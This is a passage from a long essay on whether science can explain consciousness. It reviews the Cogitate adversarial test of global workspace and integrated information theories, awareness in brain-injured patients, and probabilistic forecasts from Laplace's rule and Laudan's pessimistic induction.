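But a monkey that presses a lever is also deciding and acting, so the activity of some of those neurons might have been related to making the report. In 2020 Janis Hesse and Doris Tsao removed the levers and inferred from the monkeys' eye movements which picture they were seeing. They found that face cells in the same part of the brain carried information about the unseen picture as well as the seen one.

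### Koch's bet with Chalmers

In 1998, in a bar in Bremen, Koch bet David Chalmers a case of fine wine that someone would find a specific signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years, according to The Debrief's *25-Year Academic Wager Settled as the Mystery of Consciousness Remains Elusive*. Koch would win only if the evidence was "clear".

Koch and Chalmers settled the bet in June 2023 at a conference in New York. Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled* reports that Chalmers told the audience, "It's clear that things are not clear." Koch agreed and brought out the wine. He then offered the same bet for another 25 years, to 2048, and Chalmers accepted, saying he hoped to lose.

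Koch lost the bet because he badly underestimated how long it would take to find even the neural correlates of consciousness. His loss does not support Chalmers's view of the hard problem, because Chalmers has never claimed that researchers cannot find these correlates.

### Two theories and what they predict

By 2023 the search had produced many theories, and two were especially prominent. According to global workspace theory, specialised processes in the brain work unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, making it available for speech, memory and planning. The French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene developed the version that neuroscientists test. He holds that once a signal is strong enough, activity suddenly surges across a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. He calls this surge "ignition".

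The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi started instead from features that he thinks every experience has, such as being unified, and asked what a physical system must be like to have experiences with those features. In his integrated information theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another in a way that would be lost if the system were divided. A number called phi measures this. Tononi expects phi to be highest in the densely connected regions at the back of the cortex, so he thinks people can consciously see a face without any contribution from the prefrontal cortex.

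The two theories therefore disagree about where to look, but researchers had rarely used such disagreements to test theories against each other. A review cited in *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) found that only 7 per cent of experiments on theories of consciousness tested more than one theory, and only 15 per cent challenged a theory. When so few experiments do either, researchers can keep finding support for every theory for decades.

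### The Cogitate experiment

The Cogitate consortium tried to break this pattern with an adversarial collaboration. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and stated in advance which results would count against their own theory. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

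The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each turned to the left, to the right or to the front. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants pressed a button when they saw one of two targets. When the targets were a certain face and a certain object, for example, participants could ignore the letters and shapes, although they saw them clearly. This let the researchers study how the brain responded to something that a person saw but had no reason to act on.

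No single instrument shows exactly both where and when the brain is active, so the team scanned blood flow in the brains of 120 people, measured the magnetic fields around the heads of 102, and recorded from 34 people with epilepsy whose doctors had already placed electrodes inside their skulls. For the first two groups, they used a third of the usable data to adjust their methods and tested the predictions on the rest.

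| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what a person sees? | Predicted mainly at the back of the cortex. Confirmed. | Predicted in the prefrontal cortex too. Confirmed for the kind of picture, but not for which face or object it was, and hardly at all for the direction it faced. |
| How does activity change while the picture stays? | Predicted to continue at the back. Confirmed for the kind of picture, but not for its direction. | Predicted to surge in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appears and again when it vanishes. Only the first surge occurred. |
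| Which areas synchronise? | Predicted lasting synchrony among areas at the back. Not found. | Predicted brief synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and areas that respond to faces or objects. Not found with the agreed measure, but found with another that the team tried as well. |

To find out where the information was, the researchers trained a computer program to tell from the recordings whether someone was looking at a face or an object. The program was right more than 95 per cent of the time with signals from electrodes at the back of the cortex, and about 70 per cent of the time with prefrontal signals, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding the prefrontal signals to those from the back of the cortex did not make it more accurate.

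This is weaker support for Tononi than it might appear. A program could also use signals from the retina to work out which way a face is turned, and few people think that experience occurs in the retina. The participants saw every picture clearly, so the experiment did not compare seeing with not seeing. Ferrante and colleagues accept this, but reply that they wanted to challenge the two theories, not to discover the neural correlate of consciousness. They argue that anything necessary for experience should be present when people have a clear experience.

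Dehaene's most serious failed prediction concerned the moment when the picture vanished. The participants' experience changed from a face to a blank screen, so the workspace should have responded, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of surges. The method found such pairs in visual areas, and many prefrontal electrodes responded when the picture appeared, so the method was not at fault. Dehaene's side had agreed to the prediction before seeing the data, though a defender of the theory can suggest that people paid no attention to the end of each picture.

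The missing synchrony is the most serious problem for Tononi, because in his theory the connections between neurons determine what someone experiences. Its absence is easier to excuse than a missing result in the prefrontal cortex, because only 12 electrodes happened to lie in the earliest visual areas, where the synchrony should have appeared, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. But his successful prediction about duration also rested on few recordings, since only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture did.

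Neither side gave up its theory. Anil Seth points out in *Finding the Neural Correlates of Consciousness Is Still a Good Bet* (Nautilus, 2023) that the experiment tested where in the brain global broadcasting or integrated information might occur, not whether consciousness is either of these. Dehaene could place part of the workspace elsewhere in the brain, or Tononi could change the rhythm he expects, and each could keep the rest of his theory. Still, both now have to explain particular results that they predicted wrongly, which had seldom happened in this field.

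The philosopher Francis Fallon and the psychologist Michael Pitts both worked on Cogitate. In The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), they question the two theories' shared assumption that waking experience is a continuous stream. If experience has gaps, a person who looks at a face for 1.5 seconds may not experience the face the whole time, and researchers who look for brain activity lasting exactly as long are looking for the wrong thing. This would help explain the puzzling results about duration, but researchers would need a way to detect gaps that people do not notice in their own experience.

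### Tests since Cogitate

Dehaene has since argued that recordings from single neurons support his theory better than the Cogitate recordings did. In a lecture at the Collège de France (2026), he presented evidence that groups of prefrontal cells distinguish between 10 to 15 pictures, even when no report is required and five pictures appear within half a second. This answers part of the complaint that the prefrontal cortex contains too little detail, since an electrode that pools thousands of cells could miss such patterns. However, it is doubtful that anyone consciously sees every picture in such a fast stream. If the cells register them all, their activity alone does not show which pictures a person experiences.

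Another 2025 result concerns the link between awareness and attention, which is important to many workspace theorists. People who are busy with a task often fail to report something obvious, and researchers have usually concluded that they did not see it. The Transmitter's *Attention not necessary for visual awareness, large study suggests* reports that most participants who said they had not noticed a red line could still guess its colour and position. Perhaps they saw it dimly and were reluctant to say so. But people with blindsight also guess well about things they say they do not see, so correct guesses do not prove that the participants experienced the line.

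*Methodological issues in consciousness research* noted in September 2025 that Cogitate was the only project in its programme of adversarial collaborations to have published results. The others have published plans. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues will test the same two theories as Cogitate in monkeys and mice, where they can record from individual cells (*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, 2026).

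*The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a third theory, which holds that what a person sees changes only when the brain actively seeks information, for example by moving the eyes or shifting attention. When someone stares at the centre of a screen while a pattern rotates, a motionless dot near the edge disappears from view although it is still there. In one condition, participants will then look towards the dot's position. In the other, they will keep their eyes still while a computer moves the display to produce the same image on the retina. If the theory is right, the dot should reappear sooner when participants move their eyes. A negative result would be strong evidence against this prediction, but the researchers define active inference so broadly that it may not stop entirely unless a person is unconscious, so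 they can reduce it but cannot easily test what happens without it.

*Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a more unusual test of Tononi's theory. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, so the corresponding part of the visual cortex has different connections from its surroundings. Tononi thinks the experience of space depends on such connections, even among neurons that are not firing, so he predicts that distances across the blind spot should look slightly distorted. Most other theorists explain experience by neural activity and would not have thought to look for this distortion.

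### Is integrated information theory science?

In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to news reports that treated it as a leading theory after the first Cogitate results, and argued that those experiments had not tested the theory's central claims. They also worried that the theory might influence decisions about coma patients, embryos and animals. *Nature Neuroscience* published a fuller version of their argument in 2025, with a reply from Tononi and his supporters.

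The theory has strange consequences. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked out that, by its definition of information, a compact disc player running error-correcting codes could be far more conscious than a person. Koch, who became a supporter, once suggested that even a proton might be slightly conscious. Supporters accept that some simple devices would be conscious and do not think common sense can refute this, but nobody can check the claim because such devices cannot report what they experience.

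Phi is also impossible to calculate for a brain. To find it, one has to compare the ways of dividing the system. Even if one considers only divisions into two groups, a system of *n* parts has

2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1

of them. The tiny worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, which gives about 4 × 10⁹⁰ divisions, far too many for any computer to compare. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Researchers have to use rough substitutes for phi, and when a prediction fails, the substitute may be to blame.

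"Pseudoscience" is nevertheless the wrong word. Tononi stated in advance what would count against his theory, and one of his predictions failed. His critics are right that this failure leaves the central claim untouched, but the same is true of the workspace theory, which few of them call pseudoscience. The central claim is better understood as a proposed psychophysical law of the kind Chalmers wants. It implies an answer for every possible system, including many where nobody could check the answer. For instance, it implies that Levine's aliens with hydraulic nerves would feel pain if their valves affected one another in the same way as the relevant neurons.

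### Finding awareness in patients who cannot respond

Research on brain-injured patients has had clearer success. After a severe injury, some people open their eyes but never respond to anyone, and until 2006 most doctors assumed that these patients were unaware. That year the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues asked one such patient, a 23-year-old woman, to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. In the scanner, each request produced the same pattern of brain activity as in healthy volunteers. The activity lasted about half a minute, until the researchers told her to rest, so it was unlikely to be an automatic reaction to the word "tennis".

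In 2010 Martin Monti, Owen and colleagues tested 54 patients and found five who could do such tasks. One of them correctly answered five of six questions about his life by imagining tennis for "yes" and walking for "no". In 2024 Yelena Bodien and colleagues published a much larger study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of 241 patients who showed no response to commands at the bedside, 60, or 25 per cent, followed instructions mentally when tested with a brain scanner or scalp electrodes.

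The test misses many conscious people. Bodien and colleagues also examined 112 patients who *could* respond at the bedside, and only 43 (38 per cent) passed. Patients may fail because they are asleep, or because they are aware but cannot understand or remember the instructions. Failing is therefore poor evidence that a patient lacks awareness, although passing is good evidence of it.

Another method requires no cooperation from the patient. Researchers send a magnetic pulse through the skull and record how the brain's electrical activity responds. In deep sleep the response is usually either confined to one place or much the same everywhere. In an awake person, it spreads widely and takes a different form in different regions. The perturbational complexity index measures this by how hard the recording is to compress, as a computer can shrink a page filled with one letter much further than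 a page of prose:

PCI = c · log₂L / (L · H)

The researchers turn the recording into a grid of ones and zeros that shows where and when the brain responded. L is the number of entries in the grid, c is the number of distinct patterns the compression program finds, and H corrects for the proportion of ones.

In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues measured the index in 150 people who could say whether they had been having experiences at the time, including some who had been dreaming or under anaesthetics. A threshold of 0.31 separated experience from its absence in every case. They then tested 38 patients who showed small but definite signs of awareness, and 36 scored above the threshold, as did 9 of 43 patients who showed no such signs. In *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* (2026), Boly describes the index as moving towards clinical use.

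Owen and the neuroscientist Melvyn Goodale argue from the tennis experiment that careful experiments have achieved more than grand theories, which they consider too flexible to be refuted (Highfield, *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, 2026). None of the leading theories led Owen to scan his patient. But Tononi and his colleagues did develop the complexity index from a theory, which holds that consciousness requires activity that is both unified and varied. The index's success does not confirm that theory, since Dehaene would also expect a conscious brain to respond widely and in complicated ways.

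### What researchers have established

Cleeremans and colleagues think it is easy to underestimate the progress. They consider it well established that the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with it, are strongly involved in consciousness. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, is not strongly involved, although it has most of the brain's neurons. Researchers have also linked different parts of the cortex to different contents of experience, such as emotions and the sense of controlling one's actions. They have ruled out some ideas too, including the claim that 40-hertz rhythms occur only during consciousness, because these rhythms also occur in anaesthetised animals.

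The same three authors admit to a sense of "uneasy stasis" and cite a recent review that found more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. Many of these are philosophical approaches that no experiment could eliminate, so the number doesn't show that the field has learned nothing. But researchers have proposed theories much faster than they have ruled them out.

Cleeremans and colleagues also point out that the field has mostly studied how conscious perception differs from unconscious processing, and less often how one experience differs from another. An experimenter can find out whether someone noticed a face by asking a yes-or-no question. It is harder to describe how the face looks to that person, and harder still to say which features of the brain would make it look that way.

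### Seth's "real problem"

Seth wants researchers to concentrate on explaining why each experience has the properties it has, such as why vision seems to present objects arranged in space while an emotion does not. He calls this the "real problem" of consciousness, to distinguish it from Chalmers's hard problem. He accepts that experiences exist and wants to explain, predict and eventually control their properties in terms of what happens in the brain and body. He compares this approach to the one biologists took to life, and hopes that the hard problem will gradually lose its force.

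His own explanations use predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the guesses when the signals do not fit. What someone perceives is the brain's current best guess. In a simple version, the brain combines an expected value *m* with a sensory measurement *x*:

estimate = (w₁m + w₂x) / (w₁ + w₂)

The more reliable source gets the larger of the two weights, w₁ and w₂. In fog, for example, the senses are less reliable, so expectations count for more. A walker who expects to meet a friend may briefly mistake a tree stump for that friend.

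A photograph of a dress, widely shared online in 2015, shows how such an account can explain a difference in experience. Some people saw the dress as blue and black, and others saw it as white and gold. The visual system has to allow for the lighting to estimate the colour of the cloth, and the lighting in the photograph is ambiguous. In a survey of about 13,000 people, the psychologist Pascal Wallisch found that those who thought the dress was in shadow were more likely to see white and gold. Shadows outdoors are bluish, so a visual system that assumes a shadow will discount the blue. Some people may have judged the lighting from the colours they saw, but the account still explains why assuming a shadow should make the dress look white and gold.

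Seth's kind of explanation improves on a correlation. A brain scan might show that one area is more active in people who see white and gold, but that would not explain why the activity goes with white rather than blue. In Seth's kind of explanation, the properties of the process match those of the experience closely enough that one could predict the experience from the process.

Lundh, in *“Being You. A New Science of Consciousness” by Anil Seth* (2026), praises Seth's attention to what experience is like, but objects that he tries to reduce all experience to predictive processing. This is a risk with such a general theory, because almost any experience can be redescribed as a guess. But the proposal does not depend on predictive processing, so researchers who reject the theory could still adopt it.

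### From correlation to explanation

If a brain process helps to produce an experience, changing the process should change the experience. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues passed a weak current through electrodes in a patient's fusiform gyrus, an area that responds strongly to faces. The patient said that Parvizi's face had changed into somebody else's, although his clothes looked the same. This showed that activity in the area affects how faces look, which a correlation alone could not have shown.

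An explanation should also cover cases that researchers did not use to build it, and show why some brain activity goes with experience while other activity does not. Proponents of the leading theories attempt this. Tononi explains that the cerebellum is irrelevant to consciousness because its circuits work largely independently of one another, and a workspace theorist can say that the cerebellum does not broadcast information. These are the beginnings of an explanation, but both theorists already knew that the cerebellum was irrelevant, and this fact does not help anyone choose between their theories. The blind-spot experiment will be more informative because Tononi has predicted a feature of experience from the brain's wiring before anyone has measured it.

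Researchers have moved a little beyond collecting correlations. They can change some experiences by intervening in the brain and explain some differences between experiences. This counts against the strongest form of Love's claim that science cannot reach experience at all, since the way a face or a dress looks is part of experience. Researchers have made the most progress where they could compare one experience with another or with its absence. Such comparisons concern the structure of experience, which Chalmers already expects to match the structure of what the brain does.

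Even a complete set of such explanations might not show why red looks the way it does, because they might all still hold if red and green were swapped in the way Chalmers imagines. Seth can reply that a sufficiently detailed account may rule out such a swap, because red is also warmer and more arousing than green and has more distinguishable shades in some directions than in others. This is a reasonable hope for colour, whose structure is not perfectly symmetrical. Such an account would explain why red does not look like green, but no tested theory yet explains why the brain's estimate of a colour looks like anything to anyone.

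## What the cases share and how far they support a prediction

In six of the nine cases, people eventually did or explained something that others had thought impossible. In the other three, researchers have partly succeeded in their search for the brain basis of consciousness and have found some reports of unusual experiences true and others false, but nobody has explained sensation.

| Case | What people thought impossible | Why | What resolved it | Only structure and function? |
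|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stars | Learning what they contain | Sight seemed to yield only angles and times | An instrument, and a law linking spectral lines to elements | Yes |
| Life | Explaining fermentation and growth without a vital principle | No machine seemed able to do these things | Mechanisms involving enzymes, genes and signals between cells | Yes, except for the vitalists' arguments from consciousness |
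| Chemical bonds | Deducing a compound's properties from its parts | Each compound seemed to need its own law | A new basic law, Schrödinger's equation | Yes, except for smells |
| Energy in living bodies | Accounting for bodily movement without a special force | Physics set no limit on kinds of force, and early heat measurements did not add up | Better instruments and the mechanism of the nerve impulse | Yes |
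| Gravity and electromagnetism | Explaining attraction across empty space | Bodies seemed to act only by touching | A changed question, then new basic laws | Yes |
| Reason and language | Building a machine that reasons and converses | Each task seemed to need its own organ | A mechanism, the programmable computer | Yes |
| Sensation | Explaining even the faintest pain | Motion seemed to yield only more motion | Nothing yet | No |
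| Unusual experiences | Knowing during a dream that one is dreaming, or foreseeing the future | Sleepers supposedly cannot judge, and causes come before effects | Signals from sleepers confirmed lucid dreams. Large experiments found no foresight. | Yes, since the tests concerned what people can do |
| The brain basis of consciousness | Studying experience scientifically at all | Only the subject can observe it | Instruments have resolved it in part, but researchers agree on no theory | No |

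Comte, Driesch and Descartes each wrongly assumed that the methods or machines they knew were the only possible ones. Du Bois-Reymond may have made the same mistake about brain processes.

The failure to explain sensation has not lasted unusually long. Du Bois-Reymond gave his lecture 154 years ago. Physicists took 228 years to get from Newton's law to Einstein's account of gravity, and Descartes's claim about reason lasted more than three centuries, though Comte's claim lasted only 29 years and Broad's about two.

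Chalmers and Goff can point to a different pattern, that all six successes concerned structure and function, while scientists often left experience unexplained. But experience is one unsolved problem that has come up in several sciences, so it should not count as several failures.

### A forecast by Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for predicting the next result from a run of earlier ones. It applies when we know nothing about the underlying rate of success, *f*, and so begin by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A value of *f* would produce six successes in a row with probability *f*⁶, so after six successes we give each value a weight in proportion to *f*⁶. The chance of another success is the average of *f* under those weights:

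∫ f · f⁶ df / ∫ f⁶ df = (1/8) / (1/7) = 7/8

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. For M successes and N failures, Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* gives the general result:

chance of success next time = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

C. D. Broad, the philosopher who wrote about silver chloride, reached the same rule in 1918 from a different starting point. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) reports that Broad imagined drawing from a limited stock of things and showed that the size of the stock does not affect the answer.

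If experience is the same kind of puzzle as the six that people solved, the rule gives 7/8 for its solution. If experience belongs to a class with no earlier members, M and N are both zero and the rule gives 1/2. Let *w* be the chance that experience belongs with the six. Then:

forecast = 7w/8 + (1 − w)/2

At w = 0.5 this is about 0.69. It rises to 0.84 at w = 0.9 and falls to 0.54 at w = 0.1.

These figures are only illustrative. The philosopher John Norton warns that precise probabilities are spurious unless the facts of a case are precise enough to support them, and nobody has counted scientific puzzles the way people count coin tosses. The figure of 1/2 is especially doubtful. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the rule usually overestimates the chance of something unprecedented, because it starts at 50 per cent before any evidence. Replacing 1/2 with 1/10 lowers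 the forecast at w = 0.5 to 0.49.

The answer also depends on what counts as an explanation. If the basic laws Chalmers proposes to link brains to experience count as one, the history of electromagnetism offers a precedent even for a new kind of puzzle.

A high chance for the next puzzle does not make it likely that science will explain everything. Suppose there are 100 puzzles of the same kind, six of them already solved. By Laplace's rule, the chance that people will solve all the other 94 is

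7/8 × 8/9 × … × 100/101 = 7/101

or about 7 per cent. Someone who thought from the start that every puzzle might well be soluble would get a higher figure, but six successes alone do not justify that thought. A complete science of the mind would have to solve many puzzles besides experience.

### The dispute over w

Dennett, who holds that experience consists of functions, would set *w* close to 1, and Chalmers would set it close to 0. The six successes cannot settle which of them is right, because both views predict equally well that scientists would explain chemical bonds and nerve impulses.

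Some theories of probability do not allow a forecast until someone chooses a class of similar events. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* describes the view of Richard von Mises, who defined a probability as the frequency of some feature in a long series of similar events. He held that an event outside any such series, such as a future war between Germany and Liberia, has no probability. People who think of probability as a degree of belief can still make a forecast about experience, but they too have to decide which earlier cases it resembles.

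Small changes to the class alter the result. The six successes are cases where claims of impossibility failed. If we add two claims that held up, the impossibility of perpetual motion and Gödel's theorem, Laplace's rule gives 7/10 instead of 7/8. One could reasonably object that these limits concern what people can build or prove, not what they can explain, but Chalmers makes the same kind of objection when he separates pain from chemistry.

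Patricia Churchland offers a historical reason to distrust such divisions. Medieval physicists thought they could explain motion below the Moon, such as heavy things falling and smoke rising to its natural place, but not the motion of the planets, which they believed God probably governed. Newton later explained the fall of an apple and the orbit of the Moon with the same law. Churchland claims that it is too early to trust Chalmers's division, though she does not claim to know that it is as mistaken as the medieval one.

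Churchland also doubts that experience is a well-defined class. Everyone agrees that a brick falling on a bare foot produces a feeling. But the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought that we know the position of our limbs without such a feeling, whereas Churchland finds that clenched fingers feel different from open ones. This unclear boundary makes it hard to say how many puzzles are about experience, but clear cases, such as the pain from the brick, are no easier to explain because of it.

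Some physicalists argue by induction from the past success of science to a future physical account of experience, and from that account to the truth of physicalism. Critics usually object that this argument assumes from the start that experience is like the rest of nature. In *Consciousness, Neuroscience, and Physicalism*, Zanotti (2022) thinks physicalists can avoid this objection, but that their argument still fails because the justification for its premises does not carry over to its conclusion.

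In a standard example of this kind of failure, a zoo visitor sees a striped animal and reasons that it is a zebra and therefore not a painted mule. The reasoning is valid, but the stripes are good evidence of a zebra only if the visitor already has some reason to rule out a painted mule, so the argument gives no new reason to rule it out. Similarly, past successes in physics may be good evidence for a physical account of pain only to someone who already has reason to think pain is physical. The causal argument from the hand in the flame does not have this weakness, because it starts from what pain does.

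### Selection from the solved cases

People who argue from the history of science usually choose their own examples. Discover mentions disease, now explained by bacteria and viruses, and sunlight, now explained by nuclear fusion. *Mind-Body Physicalism (Part One)* (2011) sets out an argument from William Jaworski's textbook *Philosophy of Mind*. The argument compares physical explanations with non-physical rivals such as spirits and gods. Jaworski's four examples are magnetism, the motions of the planets, life and mental illness. Mental illness is a weak example because, although few doctors now blame demons for schizophrenia, researchers still can't fully explain what causes it.

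A list of six cases drawn only from solved puzzles will show six successes whether scientists have solved nine-tenths of all puzzles or one-tenth. Such a list gives almost no information about the rate of success, which Laplace's rule requires. The six successes here have the same fault, since they became famous partly because the doubters were wrong.

A fairer sample would come from someone who listed the puzzles before knowing the results. Du Bois-Reymond did this in 1880 with his seven world riddles. Of the six besides sensation, scientists have solved one, the apparent design of living things, and partly solved another, rational thought and language. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 2/8 if we count one success in six, and 3/8 if we count two.

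That estimate is probably too low, because du Bois-Reymond chose the hardest questions he could find and people may still solve the ones that remain open. His list gives a rough idea of how often people solve very hard problems within a century and a half, but not of how many they will solve eventually.

The history supports a weaker conclusion regardless of how the cases were selected. A single case, such as Comte's, is enough to show that an intelligent person can confidently declare something unknowable and be wrong.

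### Laudan's pessimistic induction

In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, the philosopher Larry Laudan (1981) listed twelve theories that were once successful but whose central terms, we now believe, referred to nothing. They include theories of the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, phlogiston, caloric (a supposed fluid of heat), the ether and the vital forces of physiology.

His best example is the ether that was supposed to carry light. Fresnel's theory of waves in this medium implied that the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. The prediction seemed unlikely, but experimenters tested it and found the spot. Maxwell said that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics.

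Laudan's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many theories that made correct predictions and explained a great deal had central terms that referred to nothing.
2. A theory about things that do not exist is not even approximately true.
3. So success is not a reliable sign that a theory is approximately true.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, the pessimistic induction includes the prediction that scientists will eventually abandon today's successful theories too.

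Laudan's list is selective, like the optimists' lists, because he picked failures. Some of his examples, such as the theory that the balance of four bodily fluids determines health, made few of the surprising predictions that realists ask for. The ether is harder to dismiss. Structural realists answer that scientists kept Fresnel's equations after abandoning the ether, and so accept that a successful theory can be badly wrong about what exists.

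Realists also reply that current theories differ from the abandoned ones. Seungbae Park (2011), in *A Confutation of the Pessimistic Induction*, argues that current theories are more successful than their predecessors, so past failures are a poor guide to whether current theories will fail. Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, defends realism by appealing to how fast science has grown. If the amount of research doubles every twenty years, for example, about nine-tenths of all research is less than seventy years old, while most of Laudan's theories date from before 1900. But many recent theories have had less time to fail, so the argument from growth helps realism only if these theories have also passed more severe tests.

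Laudan's argument gives good reason to expect fundamental physics to change, but much less reason to doubt particular results, such as the finding that the Sun contains sodium, which survived the change from classical to quantum physics. The six successes can therefore still serve as precedents, even if physicists one day replace quantum mechanics.

Physicalism is more exposed, because physicalists who define "physical" by today's physics tie their view to a theory that will probably change. Gyenis (2025), in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, proposes a version that could survive the change. It concerns which situations people can distinguish using a theory, rather than what exists according to the theory. Gyenis claims that if psychologists can tell a room where someone is in pain from a room where nobody is, physicists can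 always find some difference between the two rooms as well.

Gyenis then argues by an optimistic induction that future physicists will still be able to tell apart the situations that physicists can tell apart now. When physicists gave up the ether, they could still tell polarised light from unpolarised light. The N-rays that René Blondlot thought he had discovered at the start of the twentieth century are only an apparent exception. Physicists no longer distinguish places with N-rays from places without them, but Blondlot never could either, and his apparent success vanished once others guarded against bias. Both inductions can be sound, because physicists can abandon a theory's entities and still tell the same situations apart.

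The result is secure partly because it establishes so little. Any two real rooms differ in the position of some molecule, so physicists can tell them apart whether or not pain is physical. Gyenis mentions a stronger version, but neither version would explain why anything hurts, and even the stronger one might be compatible with Chalmers's view that natural laws tie every difference in experience to a physical difference.

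Opponents of physicalism cannot safely use the pessimistic induction either. Gyenis reports an argument by Firt and colleagues that any theory, including a dualist one, faces the same threat if it offers a deep but revisable account of experience. Dove and Elpidorou (2020) point out that today's concept of the mental may also be inadequate, and that nobody knows what a future one will be like.

The pessimistic induction also weakens claims that science will never explain experience, because these depend on current ideas of what an explanation can be. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness & the Progressivism of Scientific Explanation*, John Park (2013) argues that such ideas change as theories do. Park's examples are Newton's law of gravity, which came without a mechanism, and quantum mechanics, whose explanations are fundamentally probabilistic. Park concludes that nobody is justified in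 saying the gap between brain and experience will always remain.

This is a good reason to be cautious about saying "never", but it does not answer Chalmers's argument from structure, because Newton's law and quantum mechanics both describe only structure and change. If a new kind of explanation went beyond structure and change, he could welcome it as the enlarged science he has asked for.

Some critics draw a pessimistic conclusion from the philosophy of mind itself. *The Big Problem for Physicalism* (Menuge, 2023) describes the history of physicalism as a "tale of persistent failure". It is an excerpt from a book published by the press of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design. Physicalists have proposed and abandoned many theories of consciousness, but Laudan himself notes that a theory can do badly for decades and still be right about what exists. Alfred Wegener's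 theory of moving continents was unsuccessful for some thirty years before geologists accepted a revised version in the 1960s. Dualists have not produced a tested law of experience either, so the same induction would count against them.

### Is a feeling of mystery evidence?

Many people doubt that science could explain certain parts of the mind. In *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?*, Gottlieb and Lombrozo (2018) investigated which parts these are through six studies with 1,398 participants.

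In their first study, 317 people recruited online considered 46 mental phenomena, such as falling in love, reaching for objects and using language. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that science could one day fully explain each one, and whether the idea made them uncomfortable. Each person then rated every phenomenon on one of six features, including how complex it is and whether it involves a feeling that only the person having it can know.

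Participants were much less likely to think science could explain a phenomenon if others rated it as private in this way. The correlation was −0.67, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is no relation. The correlation with complexity was only −0.06. People also doubted explanations of phenomena that seemed unique to humans or under conscious control, and were more willing to accept explanations of abnormal ones. The phenomena they thought science could not explain were almost always the ones they were uncomfortable with science explaining.

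A second study, with 218 people, separated three ideas that the first had combined: that only the person having an experience can truly know about it, that they know about it by introspection, and that having it feels like something. All three were associated with doubts about what science can explain. Once Gottlieb and Lombrozo accounted for the first two, the third no longer helped predict the answers. This result is tentative because the ratings overlapped so much, but it suggests that people respond more to privacy than to the felt quality that concerns Chalmers.

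The pattern also held for a longer list of 92 phenomena, among online participants and 299 students at the University of California, Berkeley. The students had taken four psychology courses on average, but those who had taken more were no more confident in science. The average rating in both groups was about 4.8, slightly above the middle of the scale, so people were not hostile to explanation in general.

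Lombrozo, quoted by the physicist Marcelo Gleiser (2017), warns that the findings are about people's beliefs about science, not what science can do. Sinai and Synapses' *Is Some Science Off Limits?* suggests that these beliefs may come from the everyday experience of being conscious and, in the case of free will, from religious teaching.

The participants do not seem to have had the hard problem in mind. Gleiser reports that they thought science could explain the sense of touch much more easily than pride or love at first sight. For Chalmers, the feel of cold metal raises the hard problem just as much as pride does. Gottlieb and Lombrozo asked only whether science could "fully explain" each phenomenon, so some participants may have been thinking about what makes people fall in love rather than why love feels like anything.

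A feeling of mystery is not good evidence that science cannot explain something, because people have often had that feeling about things science can explain. Churchland's high school biology teacher, for example, believed in vitalism because he could not imagine how living things could come from dead molecules. Whether something is special to humans also seems irrelevant to whether science can explain it, yet it affected people's answers.

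Privacy is more relevant, because philosophers also cite it as a reason to think experience is different. But if pain is a brain process that people know in two very different ways, as defenders of phenomenal concepts hold, it would still seem private and mysterious to the person who has it. This impression by itself therefore does little to show whether experience belongs with the six solved puzzles.
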